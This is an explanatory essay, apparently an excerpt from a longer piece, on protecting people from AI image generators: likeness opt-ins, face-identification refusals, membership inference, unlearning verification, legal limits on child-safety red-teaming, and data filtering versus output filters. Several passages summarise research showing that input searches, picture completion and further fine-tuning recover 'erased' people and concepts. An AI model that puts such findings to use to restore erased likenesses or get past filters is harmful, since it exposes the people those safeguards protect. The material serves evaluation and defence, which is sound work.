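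When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, living people could appear in videos only if they opted in. They did this by recording themselves and choosing who could use their likeness, and they could withdraw permission later. Dead historical figures had no such protection at first. That October, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and said representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same.

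An opt-in list is much safer for people who want to be left alone. The company holds face data only for volunteers, and a stolen list reveals only that those people wanted to appear in videos. It protects people even if they have never heard of the service, whereas an opt-out helps only those who know it exists. However, satirists and users who want harmless pictures of real people need permission first.

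### Naming the person in a photograph

Naming a stranger from a face is a separate behaviour, and the easiest one to refuse no matter who is pictured, because a chatbot can decline every such request without first working out who the stranger is.

OpenAI took this approach when it gave GPT-4 the ability to read images in 2023. The model could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests with photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, to represent private people, the company's own employees. After training, the model refused to identify people more than 98 per cent of the time, and OpenAI reported that it had reduced the model's accuracy at naming them to zero. The public version also declined to say whether two photographs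 showed the same person, as Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* notes. Microsoft went further with its Bing chatbot and blurred the faces in uploaded photographs, according to FindBiometrics' *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* (2023). To blur a face, software has to detect it but doesn't have to identify the person.

Anthropic has kept a strict rule against Claude identifying people in images, with no exception for celebrities. In 2024 it instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind" (quoted in Willison, 2024). If a user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person without confirming that the picture showed them. Anthropic's current documentation, *Vision*, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so".

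OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 has a broader privacy rule, which bars its models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online, but lets them give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. Applied to photographs, this rule would protect Nora's name but might allow a model to name a senator giving a speech.

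Google's Gemini named people more readily in informal tests from July 2025. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), gave several models a photograph of Barack Obama. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name him, while Gemini 2.5 Flash named him at once. Gemini also named all four actors on a film poster that came out after its training data ended, so it must have recognised their faces from other pictures. None of the models named Woolf from the profile picture he had used since 2018. He published results for only four images but tried Gemini on more, and roughly estimated that it named public figures correctly over 90 per cent of the time. Google's newer models may behave differently.

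It is reassuring that Gemini didn't name Woolf from his own photograph, but this may have little to do with policy, since Gemini probably hadn't learned his face. A company that lets its model name public figures but not private people has to decide who counts as public. As models learn more faces, that decision will protect more people than a model's inability to recognise them does. Woolf raises the same concern about future models. Someone in a scraped photograph with her name in the caption has good reason to prefer Anthropic's rule.

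Blind people bear much of the burden of that rule. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with little or no sight, tested GPT-4's image features before OpenAI released them. Its testers were making 25,000 requests a day by September 2023. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which a sighted person can see at a glance. OpenAI decided to allow descriptions of faces but not names, and wrote that it hoped one day to let blind users identify people too. An opt-in list could make much of that possible. A blind man's friends and relatives could agree to let his phone recognise them, with their face templates stored only on the phone, and everyone else would remain unnamed.

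## Whether removal can be verified

OkCupid's users have only Clarifai's word that it deleted their photographs and the models it trained on them. A woman who asks the owner of an image generator to remove her from it would also have only the owner's word, unless she could get better evidence.

What counts as better evidence depends on whether she wants to know if her pictures were in the training data, if the model can still depict her, or if its parameters still hold information about her. These answers can differ. A model trained on Nora's four running-club photographs probably can't draw her. The senator's face may still be something a model has learned even if the service running it refuses every request for images of her.

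### Was she in the training data?

If the developer used a public dataset, anyone can search it for a particular image. A woman who knew the web address of her photograph could look for it in a copy of LAION-5B, though a match would not prove that a particular model trained on the picture.

Most companies don't publish such a list. Only the company, a regulator with the power to demand its records, or an opponent in court can then see them. Jane Doe 1 might learn through her lawsuit what xAI trained Grok on. European law also lets a person ask a company what personal data it holds about her, though the company needs some way to find her among billions of pictures.

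An outsider without the records can only guess from how the model behaves, which researchers call membership inference. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on image models, explains that models are trained to turn each caption into something like the picture that came with it, so a tester can enter the caption and compare the result with the picture. An unusually close resemblance suggests that the model trained on that picture. The survey also describes a finding that models learn the link between a picture and its caption more tightly than they learn the picture itself. That helps a tester who has the original caption, but a woman whose holiday photograph was posted by a stranger may not know the caption.

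Results on large models are weak. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports that its test scored 66 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where random guessing would score 50 per cent. The test did better than every method it was compared with. The score, known as AUC, is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen training picture as more likely to be from the training data than a randomly chosen picture from elsewhere.

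To see what 66 per cent means for one photograph, suppose a tester checks 1,000 training pictures and 10,000 others, and sets the cutoff so that the test wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the test will flag about 41 of the training pictures and miss the other 959. It will also flag 100 pictures the model never saw, so more than two thirds of the flagged pictures will be false alarms.

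Even modest scores may overstate how well these methods work. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with training pictures from a part of LAION selected for attractive images, and pictures outside the training set from COCO, another research collection. A method could beat chance on that test just by telling the two collections apart. The paper's method still did noticeably worse on Stable Diffusion than on smaller models. The paper attributes this partly to the size of the training set, which makes the model depend less on any one picture. That helps protect Nora's privacy, but it also makes it harder for her to prove anything.

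Membership inference is more promising for whole collections, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. The 2026 paper extends its method to test whether a model was trained on an entire dataset, and reports tests on closed models, including DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. A photo agency with a million pictures might use such a test to challenge a company's denial, but somebody with four pictures has few signals to combine. Developers can also train models to resist membership inference, in several ways listed in the survey. They have a good reason to do this, since a stranger could otherwise learn that somebody's medical photograph was in a dataset, but the same defence would also prevent the person in a photograph from finding out that it was used.

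Records are much better evidence, and they would take up little space. A PDQ fingerprint is 32 bytes, so fingerprints of five billion training pictures would need about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Someone in a picture could have its fingerprint checked against the list, and a child-protection organisation could check its own lists of known abuse images without anyone opening a file. A dishonest company could leave pictures off its list, but a court could punish it for that, which it couldn't do based on a test whose alarms are mostly false.

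### Can the model still depict her?

For a clothed adult, the obvious test is to repeatedly prompt the model for images of her and look at the results, but it is hard to know when to stop.

Suppose each request has the same chance, r, of producing a recognisable picture of her, whatever happened on the other requests. The chance of at least one such picture in n requests is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants to see one with probability α needs the smallest n for which

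1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α,

which means

n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r).

If r is 0.001 and α is 0.95, the right-hand side comes to 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 requests.

A tester who makes 3,000 requests without seeing her can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. That may sound reassuring, but a large service handles millions of requests:

| True rate | Chance that 3,000 tests find nothing | Expected pictures of her per million requests |
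|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

If the rate were one in 10,000, the test would probably find nothing, and the service would still produce a hundred pictures of her for every million requests. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million requests. At an assumed price of four cents a picture, 3,000 requests cost $120 and three million cost $120,000. Nora can't afford the larger test, although a company can for a few people.

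The last column counts only requests like the ones in the test. If the tester typed a person's name, the relevant number is how many users will type it too. That might be a million for the senator in an election year but only six for Nora, in which case 3,000 clean results are enough.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that every request is equally likely to produce a copy. Copying tends to depend on particular captions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports 109 copied images from 350,000 captions chosen because they seemed likely to produce copies. Somebody who tried 3,000 of those captions at random would have had about a 39 per cent chance of missing all 109 images, even though the model copied them repeatedly when given the right captions. So 3,000 requests using a woman's name can't rule out that a caption that doesn't mention her would produce a copy of her picture.

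The tester also has to recognise her in the results. If face recognition software catches only half the pictures that show her, 3,000 results without a match rule out only the possibility that she appears in more than about one in 500 pictures.

Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model. On a hosted service, an outsider can run it only while the owner allows it, and a clean result may just mean that a filter blocked the pictures. Only the owner, or an auditor it lets in, can turn off the filters and test the model itself. If the aim is to protect the person in the training images rather than to learn about the model, checking every picture before a user sees it would work better.

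### Is anything left in the parameters?

A model that never generates images of a person may have lost what it learned about her, or it may only have stopped connecting her name to her face. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these possibilities destruction and avoidance. After avoidance, other inputs can still produce her face, whereas after destruction the model is unlikely to produce it from any input. Even destruction is not removal in the strict sense, which requires retraining the model without her pictures.

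The team tested whether erasure destroys a model's knowledge of a concept or only steers the model away from it. They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran automated searches for inputs that still produced the erased concepts. They also asked the model to complete pictures that had parts missing or that the original model had only partly generated. In other tests, they added randomness during generation and tracked what the model drew in place of the target as the erasure grew stronger.

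These are the shares of pictures in which software recognised the erased target, for five of the methods, with the share for unrelated things in the last column:

| Method | Plain request | After a search for other inputs | Completing an unfinished picture | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x, a version of ESD | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
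| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The five methods look about equally good on plain requests, which are all that most customers would try. The other tests show that UCE, ESD-x and RECE mostly made the model avoid the target. STEREO and gradient ascent came closer to destroying the model's knowledge of it, but they also made the model much worse at drawing other things. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to choose avoidance, and a subject who tests only by typing her name won't notice that the model is just avoiding her likeness.

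No single test was enough to verify removal. STEREO held up well against the searches but did worse when given an unfinished picture to complete. Adding randomness sometimes recovered a target from STEREO or gradient ascent after a search had failed. Tests like these can prove that a model has kept something, but they can't rule it out, because the next test might succeed.

They can also mislead in the other direction. One of the searches uses example pictures of the target, and a model can learn to depict somebody new from a few examples. If that search produced Nora's face, it would not show that the model had retained her face from training. The tester would have to run the same search on a model that had never trained on her and see whether the results were any worse. When a test uses unfinished pictures, the tester also supplies some of the information.

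All of this requires direct access to the model. Outside researchers can get that for an open-weight model, but for a hosted one they need the owner's cooperation or a regulator's order. The study also did not involve erasing people from a model, so it is only indirect evidence about faces.

### Erased celebrities that came back

A model that passes every test today may not pass after its next update. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model further on pictures of other celebrities. They wanted to imitate the routine updates that developers make to improve a model, not to bring the erased celebrities back.

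Many of the erased celebrities still reappeared after the update. With ESD, software recognised them in 14 per cent of the pictures meant to show them before the update and 95 per cent after it. The figure rose from 0 to 69 per cent with EraseDiff, and from 4 to 39 per cent with MACE, which was built to erase many people at once. With UCE, it rose only from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent.

UCE is also the method that did worst when Lu and colleagues searched for other inputs. The two studies erased different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether an erasure survives an update is a separate question from whether it destroyed what the model learned. A certificate based on only one of these tests would therefore be misleading.

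Erased concepts sometimes reappeared without being requested. When Suriyakumar and colleagues requested an airplane from a model after automobiles had been erased from it, the model produced an automobile. This also happened with UCE in at least one of the object tests. For someone whose pictures record abuse, an unrequested return would be about the worst way for erasure to fail.

The team also analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that some return is inevitable if the new training changes the parameters along any of the same directions as the erasure did, even if the overlap is small. Their experiments used old versions of Stable Diffusion, and newer methods may last longer, but the company making the promise should have to show that.

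The operator of a hosted model can at least repeat its tests after each update, but the maker of an open-weight model can't, because other people do the updating. Someone who downloads a model from which 100 people were erased, and trains it further to improve its portraits, may restore some of those people without knowing they were erased.

Retraining without a person's pictures avoids this problem, since there is no hidden likeness to recover. It is also easier to verify, because an auditor can check how the company built the model instead of searching the model for traces of the person. The auditor would need to confirm that the training data omits the person's pictures, that the company started from fresh parameters rather than the old model's, and that the new data includes no pictures the old model made. The last check is easy to forget, but a new model trained on the old one's output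 would learn some of what the company had supposedly removed.

### Where the test itself may be a crime

The EU's ban on intimate images exempts images that the person shown has explicitly agreed to, so an adult such as Ana could authorise an auditor to test whether a model still produces anything like her leaked photograph. A survivor of child abuse cannot authorise such a test, because her consent as an adult does not make an image of her abuse lawful.

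That leaves developers unable to check their own safeguards directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". Harmless stand-ins, like the ones Creţu and colleagues used, are one such method. An industry group takes a similar line in Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, which suggests that testers may have to concentrate on what they can lawfully generate. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

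EU law only partly protects developers who test whether a system can generate CSAM. Recital 13 of the EU's 2026 regulation states that the ban on systems that generate CSAM should not stop legitimate red-teaming to assess whether a system complies. But the exemption in the article itself applies only where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers conduct that the law treats as legitimate. The regulation doesn't create that defence, so a developer has to check the criminal law of each country where it tests. The same experiment could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another.

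In November 2025 a British Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Parliament has since passed a law that lets the government give authorised testers a legal defence for all three. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. AISI expects only a small number of authorised testers.

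The power to set up this scheme took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can be authorised under it until a minister makes regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them, as the minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). It is unclear whether any tester has been authorised. The need for permission will grow when another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect, which had not happened by July. That part makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to possess a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images, so an unauthorised auditor could break the law by keeping such a model to study it.

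Even perfect licensed tests of the original models will also miss many of the models that threaten survivors most, because those are versions that offenders have adapted. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 named victims.

The United States seems to offer testers the least protection. *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, by the law firm Traverse Legal, explains that federal law covers obscene computer-generated images of minors even if no real child exists, so testers who ask only for invented children are still at legal risk. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that the law does not properly separate well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress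 Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* sets out the Stanford proposal for a federal safe harbour, which would protect companies from prosecution if they test responsibly. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn repeated the call after the Grok affair and cited as a precedent the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith cybersecurity researchers, which came only after years of serious hacks.

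Congress does not appear to have created such a safe harbour. A Senate bill from October 2025, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*, would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, but it is mainly about finding abuse images in training data. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to enact their own protection.

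A safe harbour would allow companies to test but would not require them to. The technology blog Pixel Envy supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A broad exemption could also give a careless company an excuse for holding abuse images. Licensing handles that risk better because the government can choose the testers, set conditions and withdraw permission. However, it leaves out smaller developers and independent researchers who may have good ideas.

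Even if the law permitted the test, that would not settle whether anyone should run it on a particular survivor. If a model produced an image of her abuse once in every 1,000 requests, a tester who made 3,000 requests would expect to create three new images, to confirm something she may already fear. Testers can learn whether a model can produce such images in general without requesting images of her. Comparing fingerprints with the training records creates no new images, and a match is reason enough to retrain or withdraw the model.

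## Whether cleaning the data protects people better than changing behaviour

Suppose Pictor, the company that scraped Ana's leaked photograph, retrains its image model without it, and an auditor confirms this. Pictor no longer uses her picture, but a customer might still get the new model to produce a nude image of her. Now suppose Pictor instead keeps the old model and adds a filter that blocks every such image. Ana is safer, but Pictor is still selling a product made partly from a photograph she never agreed to share.

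*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers and policymakers often confuse these two results. It describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods can deliver. Its examples come mostly from copyright, privacy and dangerous chemistry, but all five mismatches apply to Ana's case.

### Ending the use and stopping the output

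Suppressing a model's outputs can't replace removing the data. With a filter in place, Ana's photograph may still influence the model's parameters, and it could resurface if the filter fails. Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppressing outputs is a relevant remedy if her complaint is that Pictor used the picture without her consent. A filter aimed specifically at her would also require Pictor to keep information that removal would delete.

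Removal can't replace suppression either. CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. Its training data included people's personal photographs of Mickey Mouse but none of Disney's own pictures of him, and the model can still draw him. Something similar could happen to Ana if she is in many other pictures. Pictor could delete the leaked photograph and still have a model that had learned her face from a wedding photographer's website and what naked bodies look like from pictures of other women.

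A model's output also depends on what customers give it, not only on its parameters. Pictor took Ana's face out of the training data and retrained the model, but a customer can still give the model her face by uploading a photograph.

Controlling a model's outputs also doesn't control what people do with them. An ex-partner could ask for a picture of Ana, fully dressed, in a hotel lobby with a strange man, and send it to her husband. A nudity filter would let the picture through because it is harmless in itself.

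Removal and suppression can both have unintended effects. One unlearning method aimed at Angelina Jolie also made nearly every other celebrity unrecognisable.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that courts and regulators should ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, which might include both removing particular training data and suppressing related outputs. They single out CSAM as a case where removal may be necessary even though it isn't sufficient. The same seems true of leaked intimate pictures.

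### Deciding which pictures to remove

Removal works on specific items in a dataset. If Ana wants only the leaked photograph taken out, Pictor can look for its fingerprint. If she wants every picture of herself taken out, someone has to decide which pictures count. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the removal should include family photographs with other people in them, or pictures in which she is only in the background.

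Pictor would also have to find those pictures, probably with face recognition. Suppose it searches five billion pictures, each showing one face, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The search would flag about 50,000 pictures of strangers. Deleting so small a share would make no noticeable difference to the model, and the strangers would lose nothing. On a hosted service, the same mistake would annoy customers by stopping them from editing their own photographs. A developer can therefore tolerate more false matches when it cleans data than when it refuses requests.

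This advantage disappears if many people ask, because the mistakes accumulate as they do with a long refusal list. Removing particular pictures that people point to, or whole categories of picture, would be better for most people.

### What a scan can do for the people it finds

Cleaning the data can help the person in an abuse image in a way that changing a model's behaviour can't. If a scan finds the image and the company knows where it came from, a child-protection organisation can try to get the original taken down, and the police may be able to trace whoever posted it.

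Amazon's experience suggests how companies can waste this opportunity. In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million reports of suspected abuse material connected with AI, up from 67,000 the year before. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, most came from Amazon, which had compared its training data with fingerprints of known abuse images. Amazon says it removed the material before training. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, says Amazon made 380,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025, and none concerned AI-generated images.

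Amazon deliberately set its scan to flag doubtful matches, so a high percentage of the reports were false alarms. This is sensible for deciding what to delete, but not for deciding what to report to an organisation with limited staff. The reports also contained almost no information about where the pictures came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs the centre's reporting line, called them "inactionable". Amazon replied that it didn't have this information because of how it had sourced the data, which came from outside the company. A developer that kept the web address of every picture would easily avoid this problem.

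Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found and reported suspected abuse images in training data. Meta and Anthropic said they scan for them, and Anthropic had not reported any. McNulty said that reports from companies other than Amazon were few but contained details the police could use.

### Why deleting abuse images is not enough

An image model that has learned what astronauts and horses look like can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if its training data contained no such picture. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. Much of these models' usefulness comes from this ability, but it also lets a model combine what it has learned about children and about sex, as Thiel noted.

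Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-safety organisation wrote with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, advises developers to find, remove and report abuse images in their data. It also advises them to make "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and to leave out adult sexual content altogether for tools that make people look younger. Thorn expects separating the two kinds of material to have a significant effect but recommends it only for open-source models, presumably because the owner of a closed model can add other safeguards.

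A developer can follow this advice by removing either images of children or sexual content from the training data. Removing sexual content would also remove most leaked intimate pictures of adults, including Ana's, without anyone needing to know which of the women had consented. Removing images of children would protect many families whose photographs a crawler had copied, but it would leave Ana's picture in the data. If the aim includes respecting the people depicted, removing sexual content is usually the better choice.

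Filtering sexually explicit images out of the training data has drawbacks. "Sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18", and a strict filter would also remove paintings and medical pictures. The model may still be able to produce explicit images after filtering. According to Creţu and colleagues, later researchers found that version 2 of Stable Diffusion could do so despite such a filter. A nudity filter can also miss abuse images, which may look quite different from commercial pornography, so it doesn't replace a search for CSAM.

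### What companies promised and what they report

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced that leading AI companies had committed to these principles. Thorn (2025) lists eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, and says they also agreed to publish their progress.

The shared promise is vaguer than the advice. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report on the commitments, quotes it as "addressing the risk" of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data. A company could claim to have done that with an output filter. Stability AI went further in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, promising to separate the two in the datasets for its image, video and audio models.

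Only one company in the annual report clearly describes doing this. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, uses software to separate sexual content from pictures of children. It says the software detects sexual content with around 95 per cent accuracy, and that estimating ages is harder. It also requires studios to get consent from the people depicted, and its staff look at every item, which is much easier for a company that receives footage from a few studios than for one that scrapes the web.

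The accounts from larger companies mostly concern abuse images:

- Google uses fingerprints and classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories, to remove CSAM and other exploitative content.
- Meta filters for CSAM unless people have reviewed the whole dataset or it comes from a platform that Meta considers well moderated.
- OpenAI says only that it takes steps to remove CSAM and "other harmful content", and that it reduces its use of personal data.

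Several of the other signatories had little to separate. Civitai and Invoke don't train their own models, and Anthropic and Mistral AI didn't offer their own image generators during the period the report covers.

Stability AI reports in a separate document that it filters its training data with classifiers for adult content. If the classifiers work well, they would achieve much of the separation the company promised, but it doesn't give their accuracy or mention searching for images of children. It had compared only part of its current data with lists of known abuse images and found no matches.

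The companies supplied this information themselves, and Thorn didn't audit it. A company that doesn't describe separating its data may still do so. But after eighteen months, only one company had given the public a clear account of keeping the promise, and it was a small firm with unusually tidy data. In a review of the first year, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warned that removing abuse images "isn't enough" and that more companies needed to address how models combine concepts.

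In December 2025, Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute published a newer protocol covering everything from training to the websites that host models. When a member of parliament asked the following month whether the government would make it mandatory, the minister cited criminal law and the existing duties of online services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

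### A test of removing children from the data

The companies made their promise before anyone had published a test of whether removing children from training data would work. Creţu and colleagues reported the full results of such a test in December 2025.

The researchers first compared more than 20 automated methods for finding pictures of children, using about 12,000 pictures that people had labelled by hand. Some methods estimated ages from faces, some used the captions, and some did both. On the larger of two test sets, the best method using only captions found 59 per cent of the pictures that showed a child, the best using only the image found 88 per cent, and the best combination found 94 per cent. On the other set, no method found more than 92 per cent.

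The 94 per cent method also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures that showed adults but no children. When the team used it to clean a dataset of 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27 per cent of them, although only about 7 per cent of the dataset showed a child.

The team then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, the one with 2.3 million varied pictures and another with 34 million pictures of faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on the pictures left after filtering, keeping the rest of the training the same. The filter caught only 87 per cent of the children in the pictures of faces. The team estimated that about 10,000 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one.

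The team tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses. They used this as a harmless stand-in for abuse images because both require a model to combine a child with something else that alters the child's appearance. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age.

Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to get. With a model trained on the smaller filtered dataset, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, so more than a fifth of attempts worked. With the larger dataset, the user needed at most nine. A more determined user needed at most nine attempts with the smaller dataset and seven with the larger.

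The filter had a bigger effect on how old the children looked. Raters put their average age at about 15 with the filter and seven or eight without it. The filtered models had apparently lost much of their ability to depict young children. A fifteen-year-old is still a child, so the filter hadn't solved the problem, but it had done more than the small rise in attempts suggests.

### What happens after release

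Most of that protection disappeared when the team trained the filtered models further, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. One model then needed no more attempts than its unfiltered version, and the other needed one more. The children they generated still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

Filtering made no measurable difference to personalisation. The raters were as confident that they were looking at the right child with the filtered models as with the unfiltered ones. The test was small, with three child actors and five raters from the research team.

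The same test, part of research on protecting children, used photographs of child actors without asking permission. Creţu and colleagues took the pictures from the actors' public social media profiles, reasoning at the time that publication there implied consent to the pictures being public. They later wondered whether they should have bought stock photographs, and wrote that ideally they would have asked the children and their parents. They didn't name the actors or publish the pictures, and they planned to delete the models.

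The team also tested whether a perfect filter would do better. They couldn't build one, so they used a version of Stable Diffusion that was older than Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character from November 2022. The character couldn't have been in the training data, and the model failed to draw it on request. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. A cartoon cat is very different from a child, but the result suggests that even complete removal can't stop someone from training an open-weight model on what its developers left out.

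Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. "None" slightly overstates their results, since a difference in age remained, but that difference does not justify releasing an open-weight model.

### Side effects on ordinary pictures

Removing pictures of children from the training data also affected generated pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. After filtering, the model trained on pictures of faces was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most of the playgrounds in its data had children in them. The model trained on more varied pictures generated playgrounds as well as before.

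Both filtered models made mothers look older. The one trained on faces also produced more pictures of women and mothers that looked like paintings instead of photographs. Filtering didn't make it harder to get a picture of a woman, and in some cases it made it easier to get one of a mother, perhaps because there were fewer children to interfere. General measures of picture quality mostly stayed the same.

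Creţu and colleagues also tried more selective filters, which removed fewer pictures of adults by mistake. These fixed some problems in one model but created new ones in the other. The damage is modest, and they expect larger datasets to reduce some of it. Making mothers look older is a small drawback if the filter prevents abuse images, but it is harder to justify if the filter prevents very few of them.

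### Six per cent of 100 million

A filter that finds 94 per cent of children sounds effective until someone applies it to a large dataset. If a dataset has 100 million pictures of children, and the filter performs as well as the best one did in the tests, then

pictures missed = 100,000,000 × (1 − 0.939) = 6,100,000.

At the 87 per cent rate the team got on pictures of faces, the filter would miss about 13 million. A model can learn a celebrity's face from a few hundred pictures, so six million are surely enough for it to learn what children look like in general. The filter would have to find 99.999 per cent of the pictures to leave only 1,000 behind.

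If a second filter also missed 6.1 per cent, and its mistakes had nothing to do with the first filter's, about 372,000 pictures would still get past both. The real number would probably be higher, because the two filters would tend to miss the same pictures, such as a child seen from behind or a pair of small hands.

People could screen pictures better than software, and the cost isn't absurd for the largest companies. At one second per picture, about 700 people working full time could look through five billion pictures in a year. They would make mistakes at that speed. Some would also see records of abuse, so a company should remove known abuse images first and offer the reviewers proper support.

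The filter that missed six million pictures also removed 94 million, and the children in those 94 million no longer contribute to a product they never agreed to. With six million pictures left, the filter does little to stop a model from depicting children. But it does prevent most of the use of children's pictures without consent, and each further picture it finds benefits someone.

Creţu and colleagues tested data cleaning only for the first aim, so their results are weak evidence against using it for the second. They also removed only images of ordinary children. They didn't test a dataset without sexual content, or filtering combined with other safeguards, and they acknowledge that real abuse images are more complex than images of a child wearing glasses.

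### Comparing the measures

The table shows what each measure can do for a woman whose picture is in the training data. Cleaning here includes training a new model on the cleaned data, because LAION's reissued dataset did not change existing models.

| Measure | Near copies of her picture | Naming her from a photograph | Sexual images of her | Use of her picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, hosted model | Prevents copies if it removes every version of the picture | Keeps the model from learning her name from removed captions | Does little if users can supply photographs | Ends it |
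| Cleaning, open-weight model | Same, unless someone trains on the picture again | Same, unless someone teaches the model her name and face | Does very little | Ends it for the new model |
| Unlearning, hosted model | Stops some copies, but others may return | Unknown, since the studies tested image generators | Can weaken a likeness, often only for requests by name | Doesn't reliably end it |
| Unlearning, open-weight model | Further training may undo it | Unknown | Further training may undo it | Doesn't reliably end it |
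| Refusal, hosted model | Catches known pictures if the owner checks outputs | Can cover everyone | Can cover everyone, with some failures | Continues |
| Refusal, open-weight model | Depends on whoever runs the copy | Depends on whoever runs the copy | Depends on whoever runs the copy | Continues |
| Withdrawal, hosted model | Ends them for that model | Ends it for that model | Ends them for that model, but not for its competitors | Ends it if the owner also deletes the model |
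| Withdrawal, open-weight model | Existing copies still work | Existing copies still work | Existing copies still work | Continues in existing copies |

For a hosted model, refusal does most to prevent sexual images. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that 22 per cent of attempts to get a forbidden picture from a model with cleaned data would succeed, which is about the rate in the experiment that took 12 attempts. Suppose also that the owner adds an output filter that misses one forbidden picture in 1,000. The chance that an attempt succeeds is now

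0.22 × 0.001 = 0.00022,

and a user would need about 13,600 attempts, instead of 12, for a 95 per cent chance of success. An owner that watches for abuse has a good chance of noticing thousands of forbidden requests and closing the account. The output filter in this example accounts for nearly all the improvement, whereas cleaning had added only a few attempts. Real filters tend to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of picture, so the true number could be much lower.

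The owner of an open-weight model can't rely on that filter, so cleaning the data matters more before an open release. The removed pictures stay out of every copy of the model unless somebody trains it on them again. Cleaning protects Ana much better from a near copy of her photograph than from a new fake.
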